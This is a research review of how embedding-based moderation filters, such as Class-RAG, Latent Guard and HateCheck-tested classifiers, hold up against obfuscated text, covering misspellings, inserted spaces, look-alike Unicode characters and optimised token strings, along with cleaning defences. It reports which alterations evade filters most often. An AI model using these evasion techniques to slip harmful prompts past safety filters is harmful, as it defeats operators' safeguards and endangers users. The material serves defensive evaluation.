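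A moderator's performance can depend on the variety and balance of its case library as well as the library's size. In Lu and colleagues' voting system for Xiaohongshu, growing the library from 1,000 to 40,000 cases raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 64.0 to 83.8. At the full size, F1 fell to 69.5 when three quarters of the cases were near-duplicates, and to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest. An operator who adds altered copies of existing examples, a defence discussed later, would be adding such near-duplicates.

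Retrieving more examples for each prompt also helped Class-RAG. The I2P++ average rose from 0.303 with no examples to 0.632 with two, 0.677 with the usual four and 0.721 with eight. Going from four to eight improved split words the most, from 0.613 to 0.724. Splitting words may push relevant examples a few places down the list, where retrieving eight still includes them. Look-alikes gained nothing (0.549 against 0.540), so the useful examples may have been much further down. Extra examples add computation to every request because the language model has to process them, whereas a larger library adds little.

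### When the examples mislead

If obfuscation causes the encoder to retrieve bad examples, the outcome depends on how much the language model relies on them. Chen and colleagues tested an extreme case by swapping every label in the CoPro library and removing the explanations. The model classified 99.5% of the safe prompts as unsafe, but only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts as safe. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training. The published counts add up to 17,260 prompts, more than the 16,344 in the test set, so the percentages may be slightly off.

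Misleading examples alone rarely make the model classify a harmful prompt as safe, which makes it harder to get such a prompt past the filter. This also makes it harder for an operator to correct false alarms by adding safe examples. Lu and colleagues found a related weakness when they tested their own version of Class-RAG before and after a policy change that exempted some posts from stricter labels. Its average precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0%, while that of their voting system fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%.

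Swapped labels are an artificial error. An encoder confused by odd spelling is more likely to return irrelevant examples than mislabeled ones, but irrelevant examples can also hurt performance. On I2P++, Class-RAG averaged 0.303 with no examples and 0.235 with examples from the CoPro library. On Unsafe Diffusion, the corresponding scores were 0.932 and 0.914. The model scored higher without examples in both cases, even though it had always been given four during training.

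In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity in models that hadn't been trained to use retrieved text. They tested five language models as guards, which label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models. For each of 6,795 harmful requests, they compared each guard's judgement of the request alone with its judgement after five harmless Wikipedia passages were added.

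The passages changed 10.9% of the judgements on average, from about 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Of those changes, 72% turned a correct judgement into a wrong one. Judgements of language models' answers to the requests changed in 8.4% of cases. One passage was enough to cause much of the effect. Replacing relevant passages with random ones reduced the effect for some guards and increased it for others.

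On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the passages changed about 14% of judgements, and most of those changes were corrections. The researchers suggest that neutral, informative text makes guards more likely to judge a request safe, which would reduce false alarms but cause more misses.

Making GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its rate of changed judgements by only about half a percentage point for requests and 1.5 points for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the passages also reduced the changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards that judged requests, a larger share of the remaining changes was harmful.

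These percentages don't apply to Class-RAG, because its model is supposed to use its examples, whereas these guards were supposed to disregard the passages. But the shared weakness suggests a simple change to Class-RAG, leaving out any example beyond a certain distance from the prompt. Lu and colleagues' system similarly ignores cases below their similarity thresholds. Chen and colleagues didn't try this change, which would leave the language model to judge many obfuscated prompts without examples.

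### Later systems

Research since 2024 has moved away from Class-RAG's design in several ways. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) retrieves passages of the written policy instead of labelled examples. *RAR* (2025) rejects requests based on retrieval alone, so no later model can correct the encoder when it misses a match.

Lu and colleagues' November 2026 system also has no language model after retrieval. On a five-category version of CoPro, it reached an average precision of 90.0%, compared with 84.8% for their version of Class-RAG. Most of its advantage over plain voting comes from the model that summarises each text before encoding. That model might repair odd spelling, but it also copies suspicious phrases word for word, so a misspelling in one of them would reach the encoder unchanged.

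Wu, Lu and Mou (2026), in *CARO*, use retrieved cases only in training, to teach a language model to generate its own comparisons. On Chinese moderation data, their model had an average F1 of 89.2, compared with 84.2 for ordinary fine-tuning and 75.5 for their version of Class-RAG. Retrieval therefore doesn't always improve a language model's decisions, even on clean text. Without a library of examples, a filter can't retrieve misleading ones, but its operator can no longer block a new kind of prompt by adding an example. Neither this study nor Lu and colleagues' tested altered spelling.

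## Evidence from deployed moderation services and from misspellings people write

TikTok's retrieval system works on videos, and Lu and colleagues tested their text system for Xiaohongshu only on ordinary spelling, so neither deployment shows how well embedding matching works on obfuscated text. Microsoft sells text matching to outside customers, but its documentation reports no test on obfuscated text either. Most of the evidence on live services therefore comes from hate-speech classifiers.

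### Microsoft's rapid custom categories

Microsoft added rapid custom categories to its moderation service in May 2024 (*What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*). An operator names and defines an "incident", adds a few example texts and deploys it, and the service then looks for similar content (*Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)*). Microsoft presents this as an alternative to exact-match blocklists and describes the method as "semantic text matching using embedding search with a lightweight classifier".

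That sounds like the classifier rule described earlier, but according to a table on the same page, the feature uses a large language model to learn the patterns. The language model may only help to set up an incident, but the page doesn't explain its role. The page also doesn't name the encoder, so a customer can't even tell from it whether capital letters reach the model.

Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety documentation* still labelled the feature a preview in April 2026. A June 2026 version of the page describing the method has neither the label nor an announcement of a full release. By August, Microsoft was marketing the wider service as Foundry Safety.

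Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* advises customers to do their own testing, though this advice concerns languages rather than spelling. A customer could test spelling by adding harmless examples such as "Hello world" to a trial incident and submitting copies with altered spelling. Paraphrases with altered spelling would be a harder and better test.

In a 2025 test, an embedding-based detector for jailbreaks (requests written to get around a language model's safety training) missed most inputs with altered characters.

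### HateCheck's spelling tests

For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote short sentences to test 29 abilities of hate-speech detectors. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Five of the tests alter the spelling of hateful sentences.

Five trained annotators judged every sentence, and at least four agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the sentences. The researchers removed the rest, along with others built from the same templates. The high agreement is strong evidence that people can still understand the altered text.

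They tested four systems. Two were copies of uncased BERT, whose tokenizer broke up "cababge", one trained on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were commercial services, Google's Perspective (tested in December 2020) and Two Hat's SiftNinja (tested in January 2021). The table shows the percentage of sentences each system flagged as hateful. The last three rows combine the published results of several tests.

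| Sentences | Harmless illustration | Number | BERT, 25,000 tweets | BERT, 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, swapped letters | Hlelo world | 133 | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Hateful, missing letters | Helo world | 140 | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Hateful, missing spaces | Helloworld | 141 | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Hateful, added spaces | H e l l o world | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
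| Hateful, digits for letters | Hell0 w0rld | 173 | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |
| All five spelling tests | | 760 | 56.7 | 47.1 | 76.4 | 13.3 |
| Hateful, normal spelling | | 1,803 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 7.2 |
| Harmless, naming a group | | 315 | 78.7 | 44.8 | 34.0 | 0.0 |

Perspective missed about 5% of the normally spelled hateful sentences and 24% of the altered ones. The two BERT models each lost 26 to 27 points, although they were trained on different tweets. This is consistent with their shared tokenizer and encoder causing much of the loss, but the comparison is rough because the spelling tests don't use exactly the same sentences as the other tests.

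SiftNinja missed so many normally spelled sentences that its results provide little evidence about the effect of spelling. It caught half of the normally spelled sentences containing slurs and did slightly better in the spelling tests, possibly because those tests used a different mix of slurs.

Excluding SiftNinja, added spaces and digits did the most harm and swapped letters the least. Class-RAG's results on I2P++ were similar, with typos and merged words doing less harm than inserted spaces and look-alike characters.

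The last row, which covers 315 neutral or positive sentences that mention a group, makes the BERT results look worse. The model trained on 100,000 tweets flagged these sentences about as often as it flagged altered hate, and the other BERT model flagged them more often. Neither model could distinguish misspelled hate from a harmless mention of the same group. The models may have caught altered hate in large part because of the group's name, which the published examples of altered sentences leave intact.

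All the altered sentences are hateful, so a detector that flagged anything garbled would score 100%, and the tests can't measure how often a system would block harmless sentences with typos. The researchers also filled most templates with the names of seven groups in turn, so a test of 140 sentences probably has only about 20 distinct wordings.

### How newer models do

Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, ran HateCheck on three general-purpose language models. They prompted each model to label the text, usually giving it a definition of hate speech, and averaged the errors over many definitions. The table shows the percentage of hateful sentences caught, calculated from those errors.

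| Hateful sentences | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped letters | 99.9 | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| Missing letters | 94.5 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Missing spaces | 96.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 |
| Added spaces | 92.2 | 67.0 | 75.2 |
| Digits for letters | 94.1 | 73.0 | 77.8 |
| Normal spelling (average of 13 tests) | 98.8 | 82.1 | 88.9 |

Altered spelling lowered scores by an average of about 3 points for Llama-3 and 9 for the other two, compared with 19 to 27 for Perspective and the BERT models. Added spaces were still the hardest alteration for all three. Llama-3's high scores come partly from flagging too much text as hateful, since it also flagged 94% of the harmless sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

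A longer definition in the prompt that listed protected characteristics and mentioned indirect or coded language lowered Mistral's error on the spelling tests from 26% to 20%, and Llama-3's from 4.2% to 2.8%. But it raised Flan-T5's error from 20% to 22%. A filter that only measures distances can't be adjusted this way because it has no prompt.

The newest results, from October 2026, are in *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), which tested current models on the same 3,728 sentences. The paper reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, over all of HateCheck. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. Jev, a hosted model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.960 at about 3% of the cost of the best commercial language model. CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter moderation model that takes a written policy, scored 0.936.

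There are no separate figures for the spelling tests, but the totals limit how bad those could be. Suppose a model missed $m$ hateful sentences and raised no false alarms. With 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless sentences, its score would be

$$\text{macro-F1}=\frac12\left[\frac{2(2563-m)}{5126-m}+\frac{2330}{2330+m}\right].$$

Any false alarms would also lower the score, so this is the largest $m$ consistent with a given score. For GPT-6 Sol, $m$ is at most 79. The model therefore caught at least 89% of the 760 altered sentences, even if all its misses were among them, compared with 76% for Perspective in 2020. The same calculation gives at least 82% for Jev and 71% for CoPE. Both probably did better, since some of their errors must have been elsewhere.

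Not all new models score well, though. Several of the small models that Paschalides and colleagues ran on their own hardware scored below 0.8, and one built on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 0.483. The good scores may also be inflated, because HateCheck has been public since 2020 and the models may have been trained on it. Melis and colleagues could rule this out only for Flan-T5.

Later test suites differ in how they cover spelling. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages and adapted them to Arabic and Mandarin script, where swapping Latin letters is meaningless. GPT-HateCheck, a later machine-written suite, left out all five spelling tests, according to *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024), so a good score on it is not evidence of robustness to obfuscation.

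### Misspellings collected from the web

Röttger and colleagues made up their misspellings, whereas *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) uses ones that people had already written. These came from ANTHRO, an algorithm that searches human-written sentences on the web for altered forms of words, and human reviewers then checked the results.

*Perturbations in the Wild*, which introduced ANTHRO, gives two examples of flawed machine-made typos. "Gabrage" for "garbage" looks artificial to a human reader, and "dub" for "dumb" is a different word. A filter that misses "dub" hasn't really failed, because a person might not work out the intended meaning either.

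An earlier version, *NoisyHate* (2023), compared clean and altered toxic text on BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective. It found that misspellings people actually write could still prevent such models from detecting toxic text. Ye and colleagues also found that these human-written variants have different characteristics from those in earlier machine-generated datasets, so a detector made robust to random typos may not be robust to them.

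Misspellings that people write could be easier or harder for an embedding-based filter than random noise. An encoder trained on web text may already handle the popular ones, as Magomere and colleagues suggested. But people who write to avoid moderation probably keep using the spellings that worked and drop those that got their posts removed. A collection of such spellings would then include many that had already evaded real filters, and could reduce a filter's accuracy more than randomly placed typos. The collection also doesn't show how common each spelling is, so a loss measured on it doesn't estimate the loss on a platform's ordinary traffic.

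### Classifiers, matchers and closed services

None of the systems in the HateCheck and NoisyHate results is known to be a nearest-neighbour matcher. The BERT models come closest, since they share a tokenizer with many sentence encoders. But a classifier can learn an odd spelling from training posts that contain it, whereas a matcher with a frozen encoder depends on the examples in its library. Perspective's 2020 score is therefore a poor guide to how Microsoft's rapid categories would perform on the same sentences.

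Outsiders often can't tell what kind of system they are testing. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five moderation services run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only Amazon disclosed the type of model it used. The Microsoft service was an older one, Azure Content Moderator. The researchers altered texts by swapping the names of groups rather than by misspelling words.

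Their results on ordinary text include a real example of the threshold problem illustrated earlier with invented numbers. On ToxiGen, a dataset in which most of the hate is implicit, Perspective had an AUC of 0.83, but at the threshold used in the study it missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Any published miss rate for altered spelling also depends on the threshold, including Röttger and colleagues' figures for Perspective, which used a cutoff of 50%.

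Services also change. By 2022, Perspective scored some older altered examples differently from when researchers had first published them, and Google has since moved it to a model that reads characters. Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated two of their experiments after about three months, so scores don't necessarily change from week to week. But Microsoft normally retires a preview version of its moderation interface 90 days after releasing a new one, so a customer who has tested one version may soon be using another.

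## How far the findings carry over to the prompt filters of image generators

A misspelled insult does its harm as soon as someone reads it. A misspelled request to an image generator does harm only if the generator can still interpret it and draw the forbidden picture, and a check on the finished image may then stop the picture from reaching the user. For an altered harmful prompt, the chance of harm is therefore a product:

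$$P(\text{prompt passes the filter})\times P(\text{image shows the concept}\mid\text{passed})\times P(\text{image check misses it}\mid\text{shown}).$$

The experiments described so far estimate only the first factor. This includes Meta's test of Class-RAG, because it kept each altered prompt's original label even if a generator could no longer interpret the prompt.

Prompts are short. The machine-written ones in CoPro have at most 20 words, and CLIP, whose text encoder many generators use, accepts at most 77 tokens. Li and colleagues noted that changing one word does more harm in a short query than in a long one, so a typo probably moves a prompt's embedding further than a post's. But having less context also makes it harder for the generator to recover the intended word.

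### When the filter and the generator share an encoder

Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in most of this research, starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At step $t$, a network predicts the noise as $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,E(p))$, where $z_t$ is the current state and $E(p)$ is the prompt's embedding, so the prompt affects the picture only through $E(p)$.

If the filter computes its score from the same embedding $E(p)$ that the generator uses, an alteration that leaves the embedding unchanged affects neither the score nor the picture. Moving the embedding away from a blocked concept can lower the score, but it also tends to spoil the picture. To get a harmful image past the filter, an attacker needs an embedding that the filter scores as harmless but the generator still turns into a harmful image, which is harder than fooling the filter alone.

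An obfuscated prompt could pass the filter and still produce the intended picture, because the filter and the generator use the embedding differently. CLIP produces a vector for every token. Stable Diffusion uses all of them, while a simple similarity filter uses one vector for the whole prompt. The filter's threshold may also be so tight that a small change in the embedding crosses it long before the picture changes.

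If the filter and the image generator use different text encoders, the filter can miss content that still affects the image. For example, CLIP's tokenizer lowercases all text, so a generator that relies on CLIP produces the same image for "HELLO WORLD" and "hello world" from the same starting noise. A filter with a case-sensitive encoder gets two different embeddings. Lowercasing every prompt before filtering removes that mismatch, but there is no equally simple fix for misspellings.

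A misspelled prompt is more likely to get past the filter and still produce the intended image if the generator copes with altered text better than the filter does. Stable Diffusion 3.5 could give the generator this advantage, because it adds a third, much larger text encoder to its two CLIP encoders. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, as Liu and colleagues describe it, passes prompts through a language model, which might correct a misspelling before the generator receives it. Operators of such systems should filter the rewritten prompt as well as the original. Retraining CLIP to ignore misspellings, as the LEAF project does, would also favour the generator if the filter kept the old encoder.

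Research on Stable Diffusion supports the link between embedding and picture. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding five characters to a prompt can significantly change the image, and that typos, look-alike characters or sound-alike spellings in key words can destroy its meaning. Researchers chose the five characters to lower the cosine similarity between the altered and original prompts in CLIP's space, and the images changed as well, as the shared-encoder argument predicts. But both results come from alterations found by search, so they show what a small edit can do but don't measure how often an ordinary typo ruins a picture.

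### Latent Guard

Latent Guard, which Liu and colleagues published with CoPro, builds its filter on the generator's own text encoder. Its library holds harmful concepts, such as "murder", instead of example prompts. Plain similarity works poorly for comparing a concept with a whole prompt because unrelated words, such as "a man gets" in "a man gets murdered", also affect the prompt's embedding.

Latent Guard therefore adds a small trained layer that weights the words differently for each concept. The frozen CLIP encoder first turns the concept $c$ and the prompt $p$ into sequences of token vectors. The layer computes queries $Q$ from the concept's vectors, and keys $K$ and values $V$ from the prompt's, then combines them by cross-attention:

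$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

Prompt tokens relevant to the concept get large weights, and the others get small ones. Sixteen copies of this operation run in parallel, each with $d=128$, and a final step merges their results into one embedding, $h_{p\mid c}$. A simpler layer computes the concept's own embedding, $h_c$. The library has 578 concepts, so every prompt has 578 embeddings, one to compare with each concept.

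Each training example is a concept from CoPro with one of its unsafe prompts and that prompt's safe rewrite. In the standard form of the contrastive loss that Liu and colleagues use, each concept in a batch contributes

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(h_c,h_u)/T}}{e^{\cos(h_c,h_u)/T}+\sum_n e^{\cos(h_c,h_n)/T}},$$

where $h_u$ is the embedding of the matching unsafe prompt and $T$ is a constant. The sum over $n$ covers the safe rewrite and all the prompts in the batch that belong to other concepts. Minimising the loss pulls the concept towards prompts that contain it and pushes it away from everything else. Training took about half an hour on one graphics card.

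The finished filter uses a threshold rule. It blocks a prompt if

$$\min_{c}\,\bigl[1-\cos(h_c,h_{p\mid c})\bigr]<\gamma ,$$

that is, if the prompt comes close enough to any one concept. An operator can add or remove concepts without retraining. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond on top of the text encoding that the generator needs anyway.

Liu and colleagues compared Latent Guard with a word blocklist, two similarity measures without the trained layer, and a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table gives accuracy on CoPro, first for concepts seen in training and then for unseen ones. About half the prompts are harmful, so guessing would score about 0.5.

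| Method | Concept word present | Synonym instead | Optimised text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word blocklist | 0.805 / 0.895 | 0.549 / 0.482 | 0.587 / 0.494 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.628 / 0.672 | 0.557 / 0.572 | 0.504 / 0.533 |
| BERT similarity | 0.632 / 0.739 | 0.549 / 0.594 | 0.509 / 0.512 |
| Language model | 0.747 / 0.746 | 0.764 / 0.757 | 0.867 / 0.862 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 / 0.867 | 0.828 / 0.824 | 0.829 / 0.819 |

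In the last set, which the paper calls "adversarial", a program replaced each concept word with a string of tokens, searching for one that kept the prompt's CLIP embedding close to the original, however different the letters were. A misspelling keeps most of the letters but can shift the embedding. A filter that works on CLIP embeddings therefore has an advantage on these prompts that it wouldn't have on misspelled ones. The gap between 0.504 and 0.829 shows that the trained layer finds a concept in CLIP's output much better than plain similarity does, but the test didn't measure whether Latent Guard would recognise a concept word misspelled the way "cababge" is.

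The search evidently didn't preserve the embeddings perfectly either, because plain CLIP similarity scored lower on the optimised prompts (0.504) than on the originals (0.628).

Of the three test sets, the language model did best on the optimised text. All three contain the same harmless prompts, so the share it flagged must have been about 24 percentage points higher for the optimised prompts than for the plainly worded ones. Strings of nonsense probably made it more likely to flag a prompt. A filter that reacts this way might also block harmless prompts with bad spelling.

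Liu and colleagues also generated images, which provides rare evidence on the second factor in the product above. Automatic classifiers flagged 23.2% of the images from the original unsafe prompts, 22.3% of those from synonyms and 22.1% of those from optimised text. Stable Diffusion can therefore draw a concept from a string that means nothing to a person. The classifiers are less reliable on generated images than on photographs, so the similarity of the three figures matters more than their size.

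The training depended on the safe rewrites. When Liu and colleagues left them out, AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on prompts containing the concept word, but from 0.914 to 0.607 on synonyms and from 0.908 to 0.587 on optimised text. Without a near-identical safe prompt for comparison, the layer apparently learned to recognise particular words more than their meaning.

Liu and colleagues also trained Latent Guard on a different encoder, OpenCLIP, which Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses. For seen concepts, accuracy fell only slightly on prompts with the concept word, from 0.868 to 0.843, but dropped from 0.829 to 0.702 on optimised text. They attribute this to OpenCLIP's training data. If they reused the text they had optimised for the first encoder, a mismatch between the two encoders could also explain the drop.

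On prompts from other sources, Latent Guard's accuracy was 0.794 for Unsafe Diffusion and 0.701 for I2P++, even with a threshold tuned separately for each. Plain CLIP similarity had an AUC of 0.299 on I2P++, worse than guessing, so ordinary photo captions tended to be closer to the harmful concepts than harmful prompts were. Latent Guard also depends heavily on its library of concepts. Removing half of them cut its accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion from 0.794 to 0.600.

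Liu and colleagues didn't test misspelled prompts. Because Latent Guard and the image generator share a text encoder, many misspelled prompts that get past the filter may also produce harmless pictures. To check, a researcher could misspell a set of harmful prompts, generate images from the ones that pass, and count how many still show the harmful concept.

### Similarity as one check among several

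More recent designs rely less on a single similarity score. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe VALOR, which flags a prompt if any of three checks fires:

- A keyword check looks for blocked words.
- A similarity check applies a threshold rule to a list of unsafe phrases.
- A value check looks for combinations that are inappropriate only together, such as a solemn place and a frivolous act, and fires if the prompt is similar enough to both.

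A language model then rewrites the flagged prompts. Finally, a classifier checks the image. If the image fails, VALOR generates another with an added phrase that specifies a safer style, such as an illustration.

On prompts designed to get past safety measures, VALOR with a small Llama model raised the share of safe images from 67.9% to 90.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 72.2% to 94.7% for version 3.5. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't measure the contribution of the similarity check.

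VALOR's three prompt checks are better than one only if they fail on different prompts. A misspelled keyword gets past the keyword check, and the other two use the same sentence encoder, so one bad embedding can defeat both. VALOR's language model could probably read the misspelling, but it receives only flagged prompts, so unflagged prompts face only the image check. VALOR also runs in front of four generators with different text encoders, so it can't share an encoder with all of them.

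*TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hateful images, gives embeddings an even smaller role. Its system repairs prompts in three stages. It first looks for 679 slurs and coded terms, then for combinations of people, actions and objects that form known stereotypes. Finally, it compares the prompt's CLIP embedding with 49 stored concepts. If either earlier stage has changed the prompt, the system only logs the result of this comparison. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues call the comparison a last resort because CLIP text similarity is noisier than the other two signals, and they set a cautious threshold to limit false alarms.

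The last resort adds little to the first two stages, which lowered the average toxicity score of repaired prompts from 0.69 to 0.24. It lowered the score further to 0.21, but raised the share of harmless prompts that the system altered unnecessarily from 11% to 12%.

Some of the noise may come from the stored concepts. Of the 49 concepts, 34 are stored as averages of image embeddings, and CLIP tends to place texts and images in separate regions of its space. When the researchers compared single words with these averages to expand their list of terms, the similarities ranged only from 0.087 to 0.149. They replaced the threshold for that task with a language model. CLIP might be less noisy in a filter that compares texts only with texts.

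This order of stages is poorly suited to misspelled prompts. The word matcher allows for different grammatical endings, but a badly misspelled slur would probably match nothing and pass to the noisiest stage. However, TIDIER also checks a preview of the image at step 46 of 50, and if it detects harm, it returns to step 18 and continues with a repaired prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding this check lowered image toxicity from 0.16, with prompt repair alone, to 0.10. The check adds about 2% to the generation time, or up to 74% if the image needs repair.

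### The case against pairwise thresholds

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, object to comparing a prompt with one concept at a time, because an attacker only has to push the highest similarity below the threshold. Their system, DDiffusion, compares the prompt with its 11 nearest harmful neighbours and its nearest harmless ones, and a small classifier weighs the two sets of similarities. They argue that an altered prompt can't easily resemble a whole set of harmless prompts.

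Geometry gives this argument partial support. Suppose the score is the average cosine similarity to $K$ harmful neighbours, whose unit-length embeddings have the mean $\bar z$. If an alteration moves the prompt's embedding by $\delta$, its similarity to one neighbour can fall by up to $\delta$, but the average can fall by at most

$$\delta\,\lVert\bar z\rVert .$$

The mean $\bar z$ of unit vectors that point in different directions has a length below one. For 11 neighbours with a pairwise cosine of 0.5, $\lVert\bar z\rVert\approx0.74$, so the largest possible fall in average similarity is about a quarter smaller than for similarity to a single neighbour. But the average similarity also starts out lower than the highest similarity, which may leave less room above the threshold. And if a misspelling hides the prompt's only harmful word, the embedding probably moves away from all the harmful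 neighbours at once, so comparing it with several helps little.

The experiments don't establish how far the findings carry over to the prompt filters of image generators. Performance peaked at around 11 neighbours, and a single neighbour gave unreliable scores. But none of the competing methods in the main comparison is a text filter with a pairwise threshold. The harmful prompts also included pseudo-words and substitutes that other researchers had found by searching, which differ from misspellings.

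Zhang and colleagues showed that raw CLIP embeddings are a poor basis for the comparison. DDiffusion passes the embeddings through a small trained network before comparing them, and without that network the share of nudity it eliminated fell from 92.8% to 83.2%. In the paper's main results, the full system scores 99.5%, not 92.8%, on what appears to be the same set of prompts, so only the size of the drop is informative.

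Simply blocking every flagged prompt eliminated only 74.5% of the nudity. This is also hard to explain, because DDiffusion flags 98–99% of prompts of this kind elsewhere in the paper.

When DDiffusion flags a prompt, it normally still generates the image but blurs the parts that match the harmful concepts. Without a clear refusal, a person searching for an alteration that evades the filter learns less from each attempt. The blurring is less reliable than the flagging. Across four sets of harmful prompts, DDiffusion flagged 91–99%, but an image checker still judged 14–24% of the resulting images harmful.

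### Checking the image instead of the prompt

A filter that looks only at the image avoids the spelling problem entirely. In Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, the filter compares the CLIP embedding $I$ of the generated image with the text embeddings of an unacceptable concept $u$ and an acceptable one $a$, such as "violence" and "peaceful". Its confidence that the image is unacceptable is

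$$\frac{e^{100\cos(I,u)}}{e^{100\cos(I,u)}+e^{100\cos(I,a)}} .$$

The operator writes both phrases, and the formula doesn't include the user's prompt. A 0.03 lead in cosine similarity is enough for 95% confidence. Das and colleagues also fine-tune CLIP to move the two concepts further apart.

Espresso was compared with the image classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*. Each filter's miss rate is the share of images from harmful prompts that it let through, and its false alarm rate is the share of images from ordinary photo captions that it blocked.

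| Kind of image | Misses: older classifier | Misses: Espresso | False alarms: older classifier | False alarms: Espresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Violence | 90% | 20% | 1% | 8% |
| Disturbing | 89% | 53% | 1% | 1% |
| Hateful | 100% | 42% | 1% | 6% |

Espresso misses about half the disturbing images, perhaps because "disturbing" covers so many things. Its miss rate ranged from 0 to 70% on prompts from five search methods. One of these tests, "Typo+", involves written words added to images rather than misspelled prompts.

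Das and colleagues also derive a bound on how far an image's embedding can move without changing the filter's decision. If the filter is almost certain that an image is unacceptable and the threshold is one half, the bound guarantees the same decision for movements of up to about 1% of the embedding's length, which is a very small region, as it is for text embeddings.

Image checks also take more computation, because the system has to generate a picture before it can reject it. Stable Diffusion takes seconds to do this, while Latent Guard took at most about 35 milliseconds, even with 3,000 concepts. Liu and colleagues recommend running a word blocklist first, then Latent Guard, then a check on the finished image.

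### Which findings carry over

The table sorts the main findings from text moderation by how well they apply to image prompts.

| Finding from text | Image prompts |
|---|---|
| Look-alike characters and broken-up words do more damage than simple typos | **Tested.** Class-RAG showed a similar pattern on I2P++, where inserted punctuation did the most damage |
| A larger library helps ordinary text more than altered text | **Tested** with Class-RAG |
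| Encoders cope well with rewording | **Tested, and true only with training.** Latent Guard lost about 4 points on synonyms, while plain CLIP similarity scored close to chance |
| A lowercasing tokenizer cancels changes of case | **True by design** for a filter that uses CLIP's tokenizer |
| Encoders built on large language models resist typos better | **Plausible**, but these filters mostly use CLIP |
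| A typo matters more in a short text | **Plausible** for the filter, though it also affects the generator |
| Every altered harmful text that passes the filter does harm | **Fails**, since the generator may not draw the concept |
| Text that people can't read is harmless | **Fails**, since the generator may still draw the concept |

The last two rows show that a fair test of a prompt filter has to include the generated images. In text moderation, an altered message counts as a fair test if people can still understand it, as Röttger and colleagues' annotators confirmed for HateCheck. With image prompts, a person may easily read "H e l l o w o r l d" when the generator can't, and the optimised prompts in CoPro show that the reverse also happens. A limit on edit distance doesn't cover those prompts either, because they share almost no letters with the words they replace.

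## Defences that clean the text before it is embedded

The most direct defence against altered text is to undo the alteration before the encoder receives it. If cleaning restores the original exactly, the embedding and the filter's decision will be the same as for the original, however badly the encoder handles odd spelling. An operator can add cleaning to an existing filter without retraining anything. But each cleaning step undoes only certain alterations, and most can damage unaltered text.

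### The steps in order

The table shows a badly altered "hello world" passing through a typical pipeline. The text has a full-width H, a Cyrillic "е", an invisible character (shown as a dot), spaced-out capitals in the second word, and a typo.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Altered text | Ｈеl·lo W O R L S |
| Compatibility normalisation | Hеl·lo W O R L S (ordinary H) |
| Look-alike mapping | Hel·lo W O R L S (Latin e) |
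| Removal of invisible characters | Hello W O R L S |
| Lowercasing | hello w o r l s |
| Spacing repair | hello worls |
| Spelling correction | hello world |

The last step could easily have gone wrong, because "worls" is also one letter away from "words" and "works". A corrector needs the neighbouring word to choose the right one.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has several versions of many letters and digits. Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) replaces them with the plain version. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) lists font variants, full-width letters, circled and superscript digits, and fractions among the characters NFKC changes. NFKC does not change ordinary keyboard characters, so "Hell0 w0rld" stays the same. It also does not convert letters from one alphabet to another. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*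 (2026), look-alike letters fooled a detector of AI-written text 41% of the time, both before and after NFKC. A table that maps look-alikes to Latin letters cut this to 2%.

The standard source for such a table is Unicode's confusables data, which covers about 6,565 characters according to the developer paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) describes how to use the data to check whether two names look alike. Software separates accents from letters, deletes characters that are normally invisible, and replaces each remaining character with a standard look-alike. Two names are confusable if they give the same result. The Consortium doesn't intend these results as readable text. The digit 1 becomes the letter l, so a cleaner that applied the whole table would garble phone numbers.

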